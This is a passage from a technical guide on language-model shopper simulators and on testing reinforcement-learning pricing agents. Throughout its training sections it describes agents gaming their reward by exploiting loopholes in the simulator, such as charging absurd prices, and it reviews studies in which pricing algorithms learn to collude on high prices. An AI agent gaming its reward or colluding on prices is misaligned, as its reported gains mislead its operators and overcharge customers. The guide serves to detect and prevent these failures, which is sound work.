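The never-buying persona lowers sales by the same percentage at every price, so it does not change the elasticity. The correction can change it a lot. In one example from the paper, a customer aged 25 to 34 buys a pair of jeans with a probability of 95% at $11.99 and 64% at $19.99, which is an elasticity of about −0.8. If a lowers both probabilities to a few per cent or less, as seems realistic for people browsing an online shop, the corrected probability is almost proportional to (q / (1 − q))^b. Over the same price range, the elasticity is then about −4.6 if b is 1 and −0.9 if b is 0.2. Whether demand is elastic therefore depends on the fitted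 values of a and b, although the order of the probabilities still comes from the language model.

One of these two numbers, b, scales the differences between products, between personas and between prices, so it can't correct an exaggerated response to price without also shrinking the difference between a popular style and an unpopular one. If H&M marked down trousers that were selling badly, endogenous prices will also bias b. Because the correction preserves order, it can't repair a persona whose demand rises with price.

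Huang and Wang fitted the model to 60 products and tested it on the other 40, averaging the results over ten random splits. The first column of the table shows the error of the whole predicted distribution of sales, and the second shows the average error in pairs sold per day.

| Model | Distribution error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, uncorrected | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Language model, corrected | 0.94 | 1.38 |
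| Logit formula using numerical summaries of text and photos | 0.99 | 1.44 |
| Normal distribution | 1.19 | 1.46 |

The corrected language model is about 5% better than the logit formula, which is a modest gain. The paper reports no elasticities.

Their pricing experiment is circular. They treated their own fitted model as the real market, generated sales from it, and fitted a second version of the same model to a sample of those sales. With 73 observations, fewer than three per product, prices chosen using the second version earned over 90% of the best possible revenue. Both versions used the same formula and the same language model, so the experiment shows how quickly the parameters can be recovered if the model is right. It also considered only prices that H&M had charged. The 90% may be less impressive than it sounds, because in the jeans example, before any correction, the worst of the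 ten prices brings in 88% as much revenue as the best.

### Price sensitivity as an instruction

In RetailSim, a simulator that Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Makes a Sale?*, price sensitivity is part of the prompt. One language model plays a seller who makes a sales pitch, and another plays a buyer who can ask questions before deciding. Each buyer is either picky or easygoing, price-sensitive or price-indifferent, and rational or emotional. The researchers ran the simulator with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the prices of eight products:

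| Price change | −10% | −5% | 0% | +5% | +10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who purchased | 64.8% | 61.7% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 56.6% |

Purchases fall with each step up in price, which Choi and colleagues take as confirmation that RetailSim reproduces the normal relationship between price and demand. But the overall elasticity is only about −0.7, and the simulated shoppers respond more to price cuts than to price rises, the opposite of real shoppers. A 10% cut increases purchases by 12%, while a 10% rise reduces them by 2% and increases revenue by 8%.

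The prompt probably explains part of this, because it announces discounts and shows the original price beside the new one. As in the supermarket data, the effect of the announcement is mixed up with the effect of the price. In a further test with buyers without personas, removing the announcement and the original price weakened the elasticity from −0.89 to −0.48.

The high purchase rate also makes demand less elastic, because elasticity in a logit model is proportional to the share of shoppers who don't buy. If 3% of shoppers bought instead of 58%, the same sensitivity to price would give an elasticity of about −1.6 instead of −0.7. A builder should therefore match the purchase rate before adjusting anything else.

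Buyers prompted to be price-sensitive had an average elasticity of −2.58, and those prompted to be price-indifferent had −0.76. This difference shows that the buyers followed their prompts. Choi and colleagues present it as real-world variety in how people respond to price, but it doesn't show how many real shoppers are price-sensitive, or whether their elasticity is nearer −2.58 or −1.5. The trait is still useful because a builder can change the share of price-sensitive buyers until the population matches a measured elasticity.

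The two elasticities are also hard to reconcile with the purchase rates. The elasticity of a mixed population should lie between those of its groups, yet −0.7 is weaker than both. Averaging over products may be one reason. Another may be that the researchers compared absolute values, so a product whose demand rises with price counts as responsive.

Choi and colleagues tested how much of the difference between groups of buyers came from the prompt. Without personas, the differences between what men and women bought almost disappeared, so those had come from the instructions. But the "price-sensitive" group was still 3.7 times as elastic as the other, and 2.25 times as elastic when the prompt no longer mentioned discounts or original prices. The researchers attribute this to price reasoning within the models. That could explain why buyers respond to price at all, but not why two groups with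 no assigned traits would respond differently. Perhaps the labels still reached the buyers through some other part of the conversation.

A budget in the prompt can have an even larger effect. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) tested models that can interpret images by having them choose one product from pictures of shelves with 12 products, with price tags at 80%, 100% or 125% of the list price. The table gives the models' price elasticities.

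| Model | Ordinary shopper | Shopper on a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | +0.08 | −2.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.05 | −2.69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.36 | −5.64 |

None of the elasticities for ordinary shoppers differs significantly from zero, although the models read the price tags almost perfectly. Simulated demand could therefore respond very strongly to price or not at all, depending on whether the programmer mentioned a budget. The task also requires every shopper to buy something, so even the budget shoppers would still make a purchase if all 12 prices rose tenfold.

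Kim and colleagues also built a whole simulated store, with personas based on real households and a budget for every shopper. When they changed the prices of half the products by 20%, the elasticity was −1.09. Most of this response remained when they switched off a fixed elasticity built into the simulator, so it came largely from the language models. They consider −1.09 realistic because it lies between −0.70, measured for Walmart products, and the published average of −2.62. This is a lenient test, because elasticities of −0.8 and −2.5 would both pass but imply very different prices. The range also excludes the −0.34 that Bray and colleagues measured when a supermarket chain set its prices at random.

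### Realistic purchases, too little variety

The simulated store did better at predicting what people buy. On average, a category in a simulated basket appeared in 29.1% of that household's later shopping trips, compared with 28.8% for a category from one of the household's own earlier trips.

*MALLES* (Wu, Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a shopper simulator built by fine-tuning language models on purchase records from 119,252 customers. In a test on 1,000 real purchases, the simulator picked the right product 70% of the time, and 77.5% when the prompt included a summary of recent market behaviour. A model without the fine-tuning scored about 20% on similar data. Wu and colleagues write that the training teaches price elasticity, but they don't measure it, and good predictions at past prices don't establish it.

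Their method also penalises the model when a slight change in the input changes its answer, and their example of a slight change is a small change in price. This penalty makes the simulation more stable, but it may also teach the simulated shoppers to ignore small price rises.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave language models the tasks from nine published experiments on business decisions, such as ordering stock and bidding in auctions. The models often reproduced the average effects but missed how widely people's answers varied, how extreme some were, and where they formed separate groups. None of these experiments tested how shoppers respond to a shop's prices, but the same weakness would matter there, because the shape of a demand curve depends on how much shoppers differ.

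In the straight-line shop from the first section, 100 shoppers have maximum prices spread evenly between £0 and £20. Suppose a language model gets the average right but misses the variety, giving every shopper a maximum of £10. With a unit cost of £5, the agent will charge £10 and expect to sell 100 units for a profit of £500. The real shop would sell 50 units at that price and make £250, half what the agent expected. It could make £281 by raising the price to £12.50.

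Zhang and colleagues brought the distribution of the models' answers closer to that of human answers by adjusting settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped in some experiments and hurt in others. For a pricing simulator, extra randomness is a poor substitute for real differences between shoppers, because it can produce purchases at absurd prices.

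### Tests before an agent trains on these shoppers

The builder should first plot purchases against price separately for each product and persona, because an average can hide curves that slope the wrong way. If purchases rise with price by more than the noise, the model is probably still inferring something else from the price. Forcing the curve to be monotone removes the rise but usually leaves a flat stretch in its place, so the builder should instead change the prompt and query the model again.

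Next, the builder can check whether demand stays about the same when the prompt's wording changes in ways that shouldn't matter. If the prompt states a price range, the builder can widen it and ask about the same price again. If the answer changes a lot, the stated range is partly determining demand. The builder can also add or remove a budget, though a change in demand isn't necessarily an error in this case, since budgets affect what real shoppers buy. If the elasticity moves from zero to −2.3, the builder needs evidence about how many shoppers have a budget and how large those budgets are.

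When several sellers compete, the labels and positions of their products can give one of them an advantage. In the shelf test, the three models' odds of choosing a product labelled A were 2.3 to 8.8 times their odds of choosing one with an average letter. They also favoured products near the top of the picture several times more strongly than people do. If the letter matters as much to budget shoppers, the seller labelled A could charge roughly 40% to 50% more than an identical competitor and be chosen just as often. Kim and colleagues estimate these effects and subtract them. Shuffling the labels and positions for every simulated shopper is simpler and stops any one seller from keeping the advantage.

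The builder can test the spread by finding the price at which each persona stops buying and comparing these prices with real evidence. If the personas' prices cluster around one value, the fix is to use more varied personas and adjust their weights, as in a mixture model of demand.

Extreme prices need a separate test, partly because language models are too expensive to consult throughout training. In RetailSim, a conversation that ends without a purchase costs between $0.0017 and $0.141, depending on the model. One training run in the three-seller study covers 9,600 simulated months, so simulating 1,000 buyers a month this way would cost between about $16,000 and $1.35 million. A single question is much cheaper than a conversation, but most builders will still want to collect answers at a fixed set of prices and fit a curve to them. That curve can have the same flat tail as any other fitted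 demand model, so the set of prices should include 10 and 100 times the regular price, where revenue should fall to almost nothing.

The most important test uses real price changes that were not used to build the simulator. Ideally, a shop assigned the new prices at random after the language model's training data ended, so that the results can't be in that data. The builder then compares the predicted and actual percentage changes in sales for each product. The language model should do better than a rule that gives every product the same elasticity, or it adds nothing to the price response. None of these studies tested simulated shoppers against real purchases at randomly assigned prices, although the supermarket and toothpaste experiments show that such data exist. If a language model fails this test, it can still be used to suggest which products appeal to which customers, while a choice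 model fitted to the experiment determines how they respond to price.

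## Training and testing agents so that results survive a change of simulator

Part of every simulated demand curve is guesswork, and a learning agent will find the guesses that increase its reward. The builder can check the simulator before training, discourage untested prices during training, and test the agent afterwards under conditions it didn't train in.

The example throughout is a market like Hazenberg and colleagues', with invented costs and prices. Each of four sellers buys mugs for £5, charges £10 and sells 100 a week, and the demand model has an elasticity of −0.072 at every price.

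### Before training: the best fixed price

The builder can check whether absurd prices are profitable without using an agent. To do this, the builder holds all the sellers' prices at one level for a whole episode, records the profit, and repeats the test at other levels far outside the range of prices in the data.

| Price | Mugs per seller per week | Weekly profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 100 | £500 |
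| £12 | 98.7 | £691 |
| £25 | 93.6 | £1,872 |
| £100 | 84.7 | £8,049 |
| £1,000 | 71.8 | £71,421 |

Profit is still rising at 100 times the ordinary price, so the demand model needs to be fixed before any training. Checking whether profit still rises at such a price takes seconds, whereas training Hazenberg and colleagues' agents took up to 12 hours for each combination of sellers.

In a sound simulator, the same search finds the best fixed price, the constant price that earns the most over an episode. This price is hard to beat. If Christmas doubles sales at every price, for example, the most profitable price is the same in December as in June, so an agent gains nothing by changing it. An agent can beat the best fixed price only if something else in the simulator makes changing the price profitable, such as limited stock, an elasticity that varies over the year, or rivals that react. The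 builder should work out which feature it is, because the agent's advantage is only as believable as that feature.

### Limits on prices

The simplest protection during training is to keep every price within the range that has evidence behind it:

p = min(max(p_agent, p_low), p_high)

Here p_agent is the price the agent proposes, and p_low and p_high are the limits for that product. The highest and lowest recorded prices are poor limits if they occurred only once or twice. A safer choice is the price range that contains, say, the middle 90% of the product's sales weeks, after separating bulk orders from ordinary ones.

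Suppose the evidence in the four-seller market supports prices from £8 to £12. An agent that can raise its price by 10% a week reaches the £12 ceiling in the second week of a 104-week episode, and its weekly profit is then 38% higher than at £10. The gain would be 274% with a ceiling of £25 and 1,510% with a ceiling of £100. A gain that grows with the ceiling is weak evidence about the learning algorithm, so a study should report how often its agents charge the highest price allowed.

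A price limit can also move if it depends on the agent's own past prices. If a programmer allows prices up to 20% above the previous quarter's average, an agent can raise its price by 20% every quarter and reach 4.3 times the starting price after two years. Limits should therefore be based on a fixed price or on something the agent can't influence, such as the supplier's price.

Separate price limits for each seller still allow combinations of prices that never occurred. If the four sellers' recorded prices moved independently, there may be many weeks when one seller charged £12 but none when all four did.

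The best price may lie outside the range to which the agent is limited. In that case, a small trial at the edge of the range can provide the evidence needed to widen it.

### Training on many demand models

Within the limits, the true elasticity is still uncertain. Domain randomisation, a method from robotics, deals with this by drawing a different simulator for each training episode. The agent then maximises its average result over K demand models:

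J(π) = (1/K) · [V(π, M₁) + … + V(π, M_K)]

where V(π, M_k) is the profit of policy π in model M_k.

For example, four models with elasticities of −0.1, −1, −2 and −3 might all predict 100 sales at £10. At £12, they predict an average profit of £540, so an agent that has to choose one price between £8 and £12 will choose £12. Without the £12 limit, it would choose a far higher price. At £100, the four profits are £7,546, £950, £95 and £9.50, an average of £2,150, and nearly all of that comes from the model with an elasticity of −0.1. Randomising the elasticity therefore doesn't close the loophole if even one of the models contains it, so price limits have to come first.

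Training on many demand models works better when the agent can tell which market it is in. A 10% price rise costs 1% of sales at an elasticity of −0.1 and 25% at −3, so the agent can try a small increase, see how sales respond and adjust, but only if it remembers its recent prices and sales. If it identified each of the four markets perfectly, it would average £589 a week instead of £540. Training on many models takes longer, and it helps only if the real market resembles at least one of them.

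The average isn't the only possible target. Huang and Wang also choose prices by conditional value at risk, which is the average revenue in the worst share τ of cases:

CVaR_τ(R) = E[R | R ≤ the τ-quantile of R]

They apply the formula to the day-to-day variation in sales that a single fitted model predicts, which protects a seller against unlucky days but not against a wrong model. Applying the same formula across several demand models would guard against a wrong model. With τ at one half, a price of £12 scores £446, the average of its results under the two models where it does worst. A price of £10 scores £500, so the agent would keep the price at £10.

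### Penalties for uncertain prices

Another approach, called pessimism, lowers the reward for actions whose results the simulator can't predict reliably. Yu, Thomas and colleagues proposed an influential version in *MOPO* (2020), for agents that train in a model fitted to past records. The agent receives

r̃ = r̂ − λ·u

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets how much the error counts. The estimate comes from an ensemble, a group of models fitted to the same records. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) uses the ensemble differently: when its members disagree by more than a set amount, the episode ends with a large penalty.

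The choice of λ matters more than it might seem. Suppose u is the standard deviation of the profits that the four demand models predict:

| Price | Average profit | Standard deviation | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £500 | £0 | £500 | £500 |
| £12 | £540 | £106 | £488 | £435 |
| £100 | £2,150 | £3,137 | £582 | −£987 |

With λ = 1, the agent keeps the price at £10. With λ = 0.5, it rejects a 20% price rise but accepts a tenfold one, because the predicted profit grows faster than the penalty. A MOReL-style threshold avoids this problem because it applies regardless of the predicted profit.

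Pessimism can also fail when the models share the same error. Neural networks that start from different random values usually diverge where they have no data, but tree models fitted to the same records all predict constant sales above the highest recorded price. An ensemble of tree models could give almost identical predictions at £100, and the penalty, which depends on how much the predictions differ, would be close to zero. The ensemble should include models of different kinds, such as a tree model and a logit model.

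A penalty based on the number of records doesn't depend on disagreement. Rawat describes one for learning from a fixed set of past decisions:

Γ(s, a) = c·√(H³ / N(s, a))

N is the number of times action a occurs in the records in situation s, H is the number of steps in an episode, and c is a constant. A price with 400 records gets a tenth of the penalty of a price with four, and a price with no records is effectively forbidden. The method needs records of the situations and prices that the best policy would use, but not of every possible price. If the best policy relies on prices that the shop never charged, no method can promise to find it from the records.

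In Rawat's simulated pricing test, agents trained with pessimism scored 92–93% of the benchmark, compared with 24.7% for an agent trained without it. Imitating the recorded prices did better still, at 96.8%, because those prices were already so good.

Pessimism also underlies the worst-case pricing method of Cristian and colleagues, which chose £5 in the candle shop:

maximise over p: min over f in U of p·f(p)

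U = {f : E(f) ≤ β + δ}

E(f) is model f's squared error in predicting past revenue, β is the lowest error that any model achieves, and δ is how far a model's error can exceed β before the model is excluded. On simulated data with 2,000 past observations, the method earned over 30% more than the alternatives when δ was large, and about the same as the simpler alternatives when δ was zero. But with more complicated demand curves, the largest δ did worse than smaller ones. *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* (2025) addresses the common case where past records cover few prices and empty shelves hide part of the demand. It adds a pessimistic penalty to an agent that sets both prices and stock levels.

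The main drawback of pessimism is missed opportunities. In the four-seller market, all four demand models agree at £10, because the builder fitted them to sales at that price. The most elastic model predicts less profit at any higher price, and the least elastic model predicts less at any lower price. The worst-case method therefore recommends £10, but only because the evidence is too weak to justify a change. If a trial showed that the elasticity was between −0.3 and −1.1, even the least favourable model would predict a profit of £573 at £12, and the method would recommend the increase.

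### Keeping the policy close to past prices

Instead of changing the reward, the builder can restrict the policy. Rawat describes batch-constrained Q-learning, which first fits a model G(a|s) of how often the old policy took each action in each situation. The agent may then choose only among actions for which

G(a|s) ≥ τ · max over a′ of G(a′|s)

Suppose that in weeks like this one, the shop charged £10 60% of the time, £9 30%, £11 8% and £12 2%. With τ = 0.1, the agent may charge any price that the shop used at least 6% of the time (0.1 × 60%), which rules out £12. This limit varies with the situation, so a price that is normal in December can be ruled out in June. But the agent cannot learn to charge a price that the shop never used.

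*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2019) used a softer restriction. The researchers built simulated customers by imitating recorded behaviour on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and trained an agent there to rank search results. To stop it from exploiting errors in the simulation, they reduced its reward for unusually large actions:

r′ = r / (1 + ρ·max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

‖a‖ is the size of the action, μ is roughly the largest size common in the past, and ρ is the strength of the restriction.

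Their agent didn't set prices, and the formula may not discourage high prices in a market that rewards them. If the size of the action is the percentage distance from £10 and μ is 20%, the four-seller agent keeps its full profit of £691 at £12. With ρ = 1, the reward keeps rising above that price and peaks at about £835 when the mug costs around £48. With ρ = 2, the reward peaks at £12, as intended. Plotting the modified reward against price before training shows whether the peak is where the builder intended.

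Meta also had trouble setting the size of the penalty. Rawat describes how its engineers used conservative Q-learning to train an agent to bid for advertising space. This method lowers the estimated value of actions in general, then raises it again for actions in the records. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training was stable and the agent beat the existing system in a simulator. At 1.0 the improvement was marginal, and at 0.01 or zero the results swung abruptly during training.

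### Control agents

After training, a high profit means little until the builder knows what much simpler sellers would have earned in the same simulator. Four controls are cheap to run, all with the same limits as the agent:

- a seller that picks its prices at random;
- a seller that always charges the best fixed price;
- a seller that copies the shop's past pricing;
- a seller that follows a rule real shops use, such as undercutting the cheapest rival.

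In the four-seller market with prices from £8 to £12, a seller that sets prices at random earns about £499 a week, and one that always charges £12, the best fixed price, earns £691. A trained agent that earns £685 beats the random seller by 37%, but it has learned little more than to charge £12.

The random seller also shows how much profit the price range alone can produce. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning sellers with unit costs from 1 to 1.7, all choosing from the same 20 prices. For the sellers with the lowest costs, almost every available price was above the competitive one, so two sellers pricing at random earned more than two competitive sellers would. High profits for these sellers are therefore weak evidence of learned collusion. High-cost sellers earned less by pricing at random than they would by competing, so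 it is much better evidence of learning that their trained agents still earned well above the competitive profit.

Rule-based controls should be rules that make sense in the market. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, studied how a seller should price against a rival that learns by Q-learning. In the logit market common in studies of collusion, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92, two Q-learning sellers ended up charging about 1.79. When one of them switched to always pricing one step below the rival's last price, that seller charged 1.87 and earned 13% more.

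The rule did well because it made learning easier for the rival. When two sellers are both learning, each is trying to learn about a competitor whose behaviour keeps changing. A seller with a fixed rule follows its rival's price cuts and increases, so the rival soon learns that high prices are more profitable. With the fixed rule, prices settled after about 40,000 rounds instead of 350,000.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with demand estimated from the clicks and purchases of some 25,000 shoppers on the Chinese shopping site JD.com, who were choosing among five similar products in March 2018. In their model, shoppers decide which products to look at, partly by price, and then buy one or none. One seller earned 4.9% more with the undercutting rule than with Q-learning when it faced one Q-learning rival, and 3.9% more when it faced two. With the most profitable size of undercut,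 these gains rose to 9% and 6.8%.

In Hazenberg and colleagues' market, by contrast, Q-learning sellers earned 44 times as much as rule-based ones. Wang and colleagues' shoppers could refuse to buy, and no seller could charge more than its monopoly price, so a learning agent could not exploit runaway prices. Their set-up also favored the rule, because the rule-based sellers undercut only the learning sellers, never one another, and the lowest allowed price was the competitive one, which ruled out a ruinous price war. The rule would probably do much worse in a market where all sellers undercut each other.

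### The elasticity sweep

Next, the builder varies the elasticity and checks whether the result holds. The range should be wider than the evidence suggests, for example from −0.1 to −3, and every demand curve should predict the same sales at the usual price. Here, all the curves predict 100 sales at £10, which gives a profit of £500.

| Elasticity | Best price from £8 to £12 | Profit at that price | Profit at £12 | Profit at £100 |
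|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | £12 | £687 | £687 | £7,546 |
| −0.34 | £12 | £658 | £658 | £4,342 |
| −1 | £12 | £583 | £583 | £950 |
| −1.5 | £12 | £533 | £533 | £300 |
| −2 | £10 | £500 | £486 | £95 |
| −3 | £8 | £586 | £405 | £9.50 |

One way to use the sweep is to freeze an agent trained at an elasticity of −0.072 and run it at each elasticity. This shows how wrong the demand model can be before the policy loses money. An agent that always charges £12 earns more than £500 until the elasticity reaches about −1.85. Conventional estimates put the elasticity of most single products near −2, so this agent's gain depends on which evidence the builder believes.

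If the builder instead retrains the agent at each elasticity, the sweep shows whether demand drives its prices. A lone agent should charge about £12 at the weaker elasticities and £8 at −3. If it still charges £12 at −3, something other than demand is keeping the price high, such as a shared reward or too little training. With several learning sellers, the cause could also be coordination, so the builder should vary the market-level and firm-level elasticities separately.

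The shape of the curve needs to vary too. The table assumes a constant elasticity, which is generous to extreme prices. With a curve on which the elasticity grows in proportion to the price,

Q = 100·e^(−b(p − 10))

an elasticity of −0.34 at £10 means that b is 0.034. Profit at £100 is then £445 instead of £4,342, and the tenfold price rise no longer pays. A result that survives every elasticity but only one shape of curve still depends on how the simulator extrapolates.

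### A simulator and rivals the agent has never met

A parameter sweep changes the numbers in a simulator but keeps its structure, so the agent should also be tested in a different kind of simulator. A second tree model fitted to the same records would probably have the same flat tail, which would make it a poor test. Huang and Wang's simulated shoppers, which combine a language model's answers with real sales, would be a more independent test for clothing, at least at prices the shop has charged.

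The logit mug market from the section on choice models, with a fourth seller added, is a suitable second simulator for the four mug sellers. At a price of £10, its elasticities are −3 for one firm and −0.5 for the market. Keeping them the same with four sellers requires 460 potential shoppers, 60 of whom buy nothing at that price. The table compares one seller's weekly profit in the two simulators, assuming that shoppers in the original one don't switch between sellers.

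| Prices | Original simulator | Logit simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All four at £10 | £500 | £500 |
| All four at £12 | £691 | £609 |
| This seller at £12, the others at £10 | £691 | £368 |
| All four at £25 | £1,872 | £48 |
| All four at £100 | £8,049 | £0 |

A policy of charging £25 or more is plainly a loophole, because it nearly quadruples profit in one simulator and almost eliminates it in the other. The £12 policy is less clear-cut. It raises profit in both simulators if every firm adopts it, but a single firm that installed the agent while its rivals stayed at £10 would lose 26% of its profit. A builder who saw only the original simulator would report a 38% gain whether one firm or every firm adopted the policy.

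An agent that had found a real opportunity would instead beat the best fixed price in both simulators, probably by a few per cent, and would spend few weeks at the price ceiling. For instance, it might charge more only in weeks when the records show that shoppers are less sensitive to price.

Profits in two simulators aren't directly comparable, so it helps to put both on the scale from competitive profit (0) to monopoly profit (1). If D is the average score when agents meet the conditions they trained in and O is the average when they don't, the proportional loss is

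R = (D − O) / D

Eschenbaum and colleagues used this measure to test what happens to collusion when the rival changes. In training, pairs of sellers scored between 0.70 and 0.87. The researchers then took sellers from different pairs, switched off learning and let them compete. The market was otherwise unchanged, but on average profits fell to the competitive level and never recovered. When the new rival also had a different unit cost, R averaged 0.72, and the remaining profit went mostly to whichever seller had the lower cost.

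Eschenbaum and colleagues traced the failure to overfitting. Two pairs of sellers could settle on the same high price but learn quite different responses to a price cut. When a seller from one pair met a seller from the other, each misread the other's moves, and they could end up in any of several lower-priced patterns.

However, two changes restored or preserved high prices. When the sellers kept learning after they met, much of the collusion came back, but only after a very long time. The original training had taken more than two million rounds on average, which few real markets would allow. The second change let each seller see only its own last price. This gave sellers less to overfit to, and those with higher costs kept their high profits against unfamiliar rivals. A firm that wanted high prices to last might therefore prefer a cruder algorithm, especially if its competitors had chosen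 the same design.

Tests against unfamiliar rivals should be run with learning switched off and again with it on, and the results should include how many simulated weeks any recovery takes. Training against a varied group of rivals, the equivalent of domain randomisation here, makes the agent less dependent on one opponent's behaviour but requires more computation.

### Trials in real markets

Only a test with real shoppers can confirm that a result holds outside the simulator, and such tests can be difficult to run. According to Rawat, the researchers in Alibaba's 2018 experiment on Tmall couldn't run an ordinary randomised test because they couldn't legally show different prices to different customers at the same time. Instead, they compared products priced by the agent with similar products priced by people, and measured how much the difference between the two groups changed. Wang and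 colleagues report that the agents earned significantly more than expert manual pricing.

Comparing sales of similar products can overstate the effect of a price cut if shoppers switch between them. Suppose the agent cuts the price of one kettle and sells ten more, five of them to people who would otherwise have bought the comparison kettle. The comparison then shows a gain of 15, although the shop has sold only five more kettles in total. Products used for comparison should have similar seasonal patterns but be poor substitutes for one another.

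Zalando's more recent live tests are the most encouraging for retail pricing, although they involved only discounts.

Meta's bidding agent provides the clearest comparison between simulated and live results. It improved on the existing system by over 0.5% in the company's simulator, but by only 0.17% and 0.16% in two live tests of about 50 billion ad impressions each. About two thirds of the gain disappeared, even though the engineers had used a conservative training method and a purpose-built simulator. Bidding for ads differs from pricing products, but a retailer has little reason to expect that more of its simulated gain would survive.

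Collecting the training data also lowered performance by about half a per cent, because Meta randomly varied its bids, with a standard deviation of 5%, on part of its traffic for two weeks. The agent would have learned more from larger variations, but Meta would probably not have accepted them.

A trial on a few products or advertisers can overstate the gain from an agent once everyone uses it. Rawat describes an Alibaba bidding agent that raised purchases per unit of advertising cost by 35% for ten advertisers who weren't competing for the same search terms. Among a thousand competing advertisers, the same kind of agent produced a gain of 6.3%, which rose to 13% when the advertisers' combined result was added to each agent's reward. In an auction, this shared reward discourages agents from bidding up one another's costs, but among rival shops it would encourage agents to raise prices together.

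A retailer planning its own trial can estimate the size it needs. A 10% price rise cuts sales by 9% at an elasticity of −1 and by 17% at −2. If a product's weekly sales in a store typically vary by 30% for other reasons, telling these elasticities apart takes roughly 110 store-weeks at the new price and as many at the old one. A 5% price rise requires about four times as many. A trial this size can show whether the simulator's elasticity is badly wrong, but it can't check everything an agent has learned.

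Shops run by language models offer a looser comparison. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices over many months. A formula based on an elasticity and a reference price determined sales. The better models made a profit in most runs, though all of them failed badly in some. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's office, and it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and customers talked it into discounts over the office chat.

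The two shops differed in their models, goods and tools, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the simulator's error. But comparing them shows that the simulator left out haggling. Its customers respond to a price through a formula, so an agent tested only on them has never had to refuse anyone. In a later phase of the project, newer models and a requirement to check costs before quoting a price made the shop much more profitable. A price floor in the code would also have prevented the worst of the early losses, and adding one would have taken almost no work.
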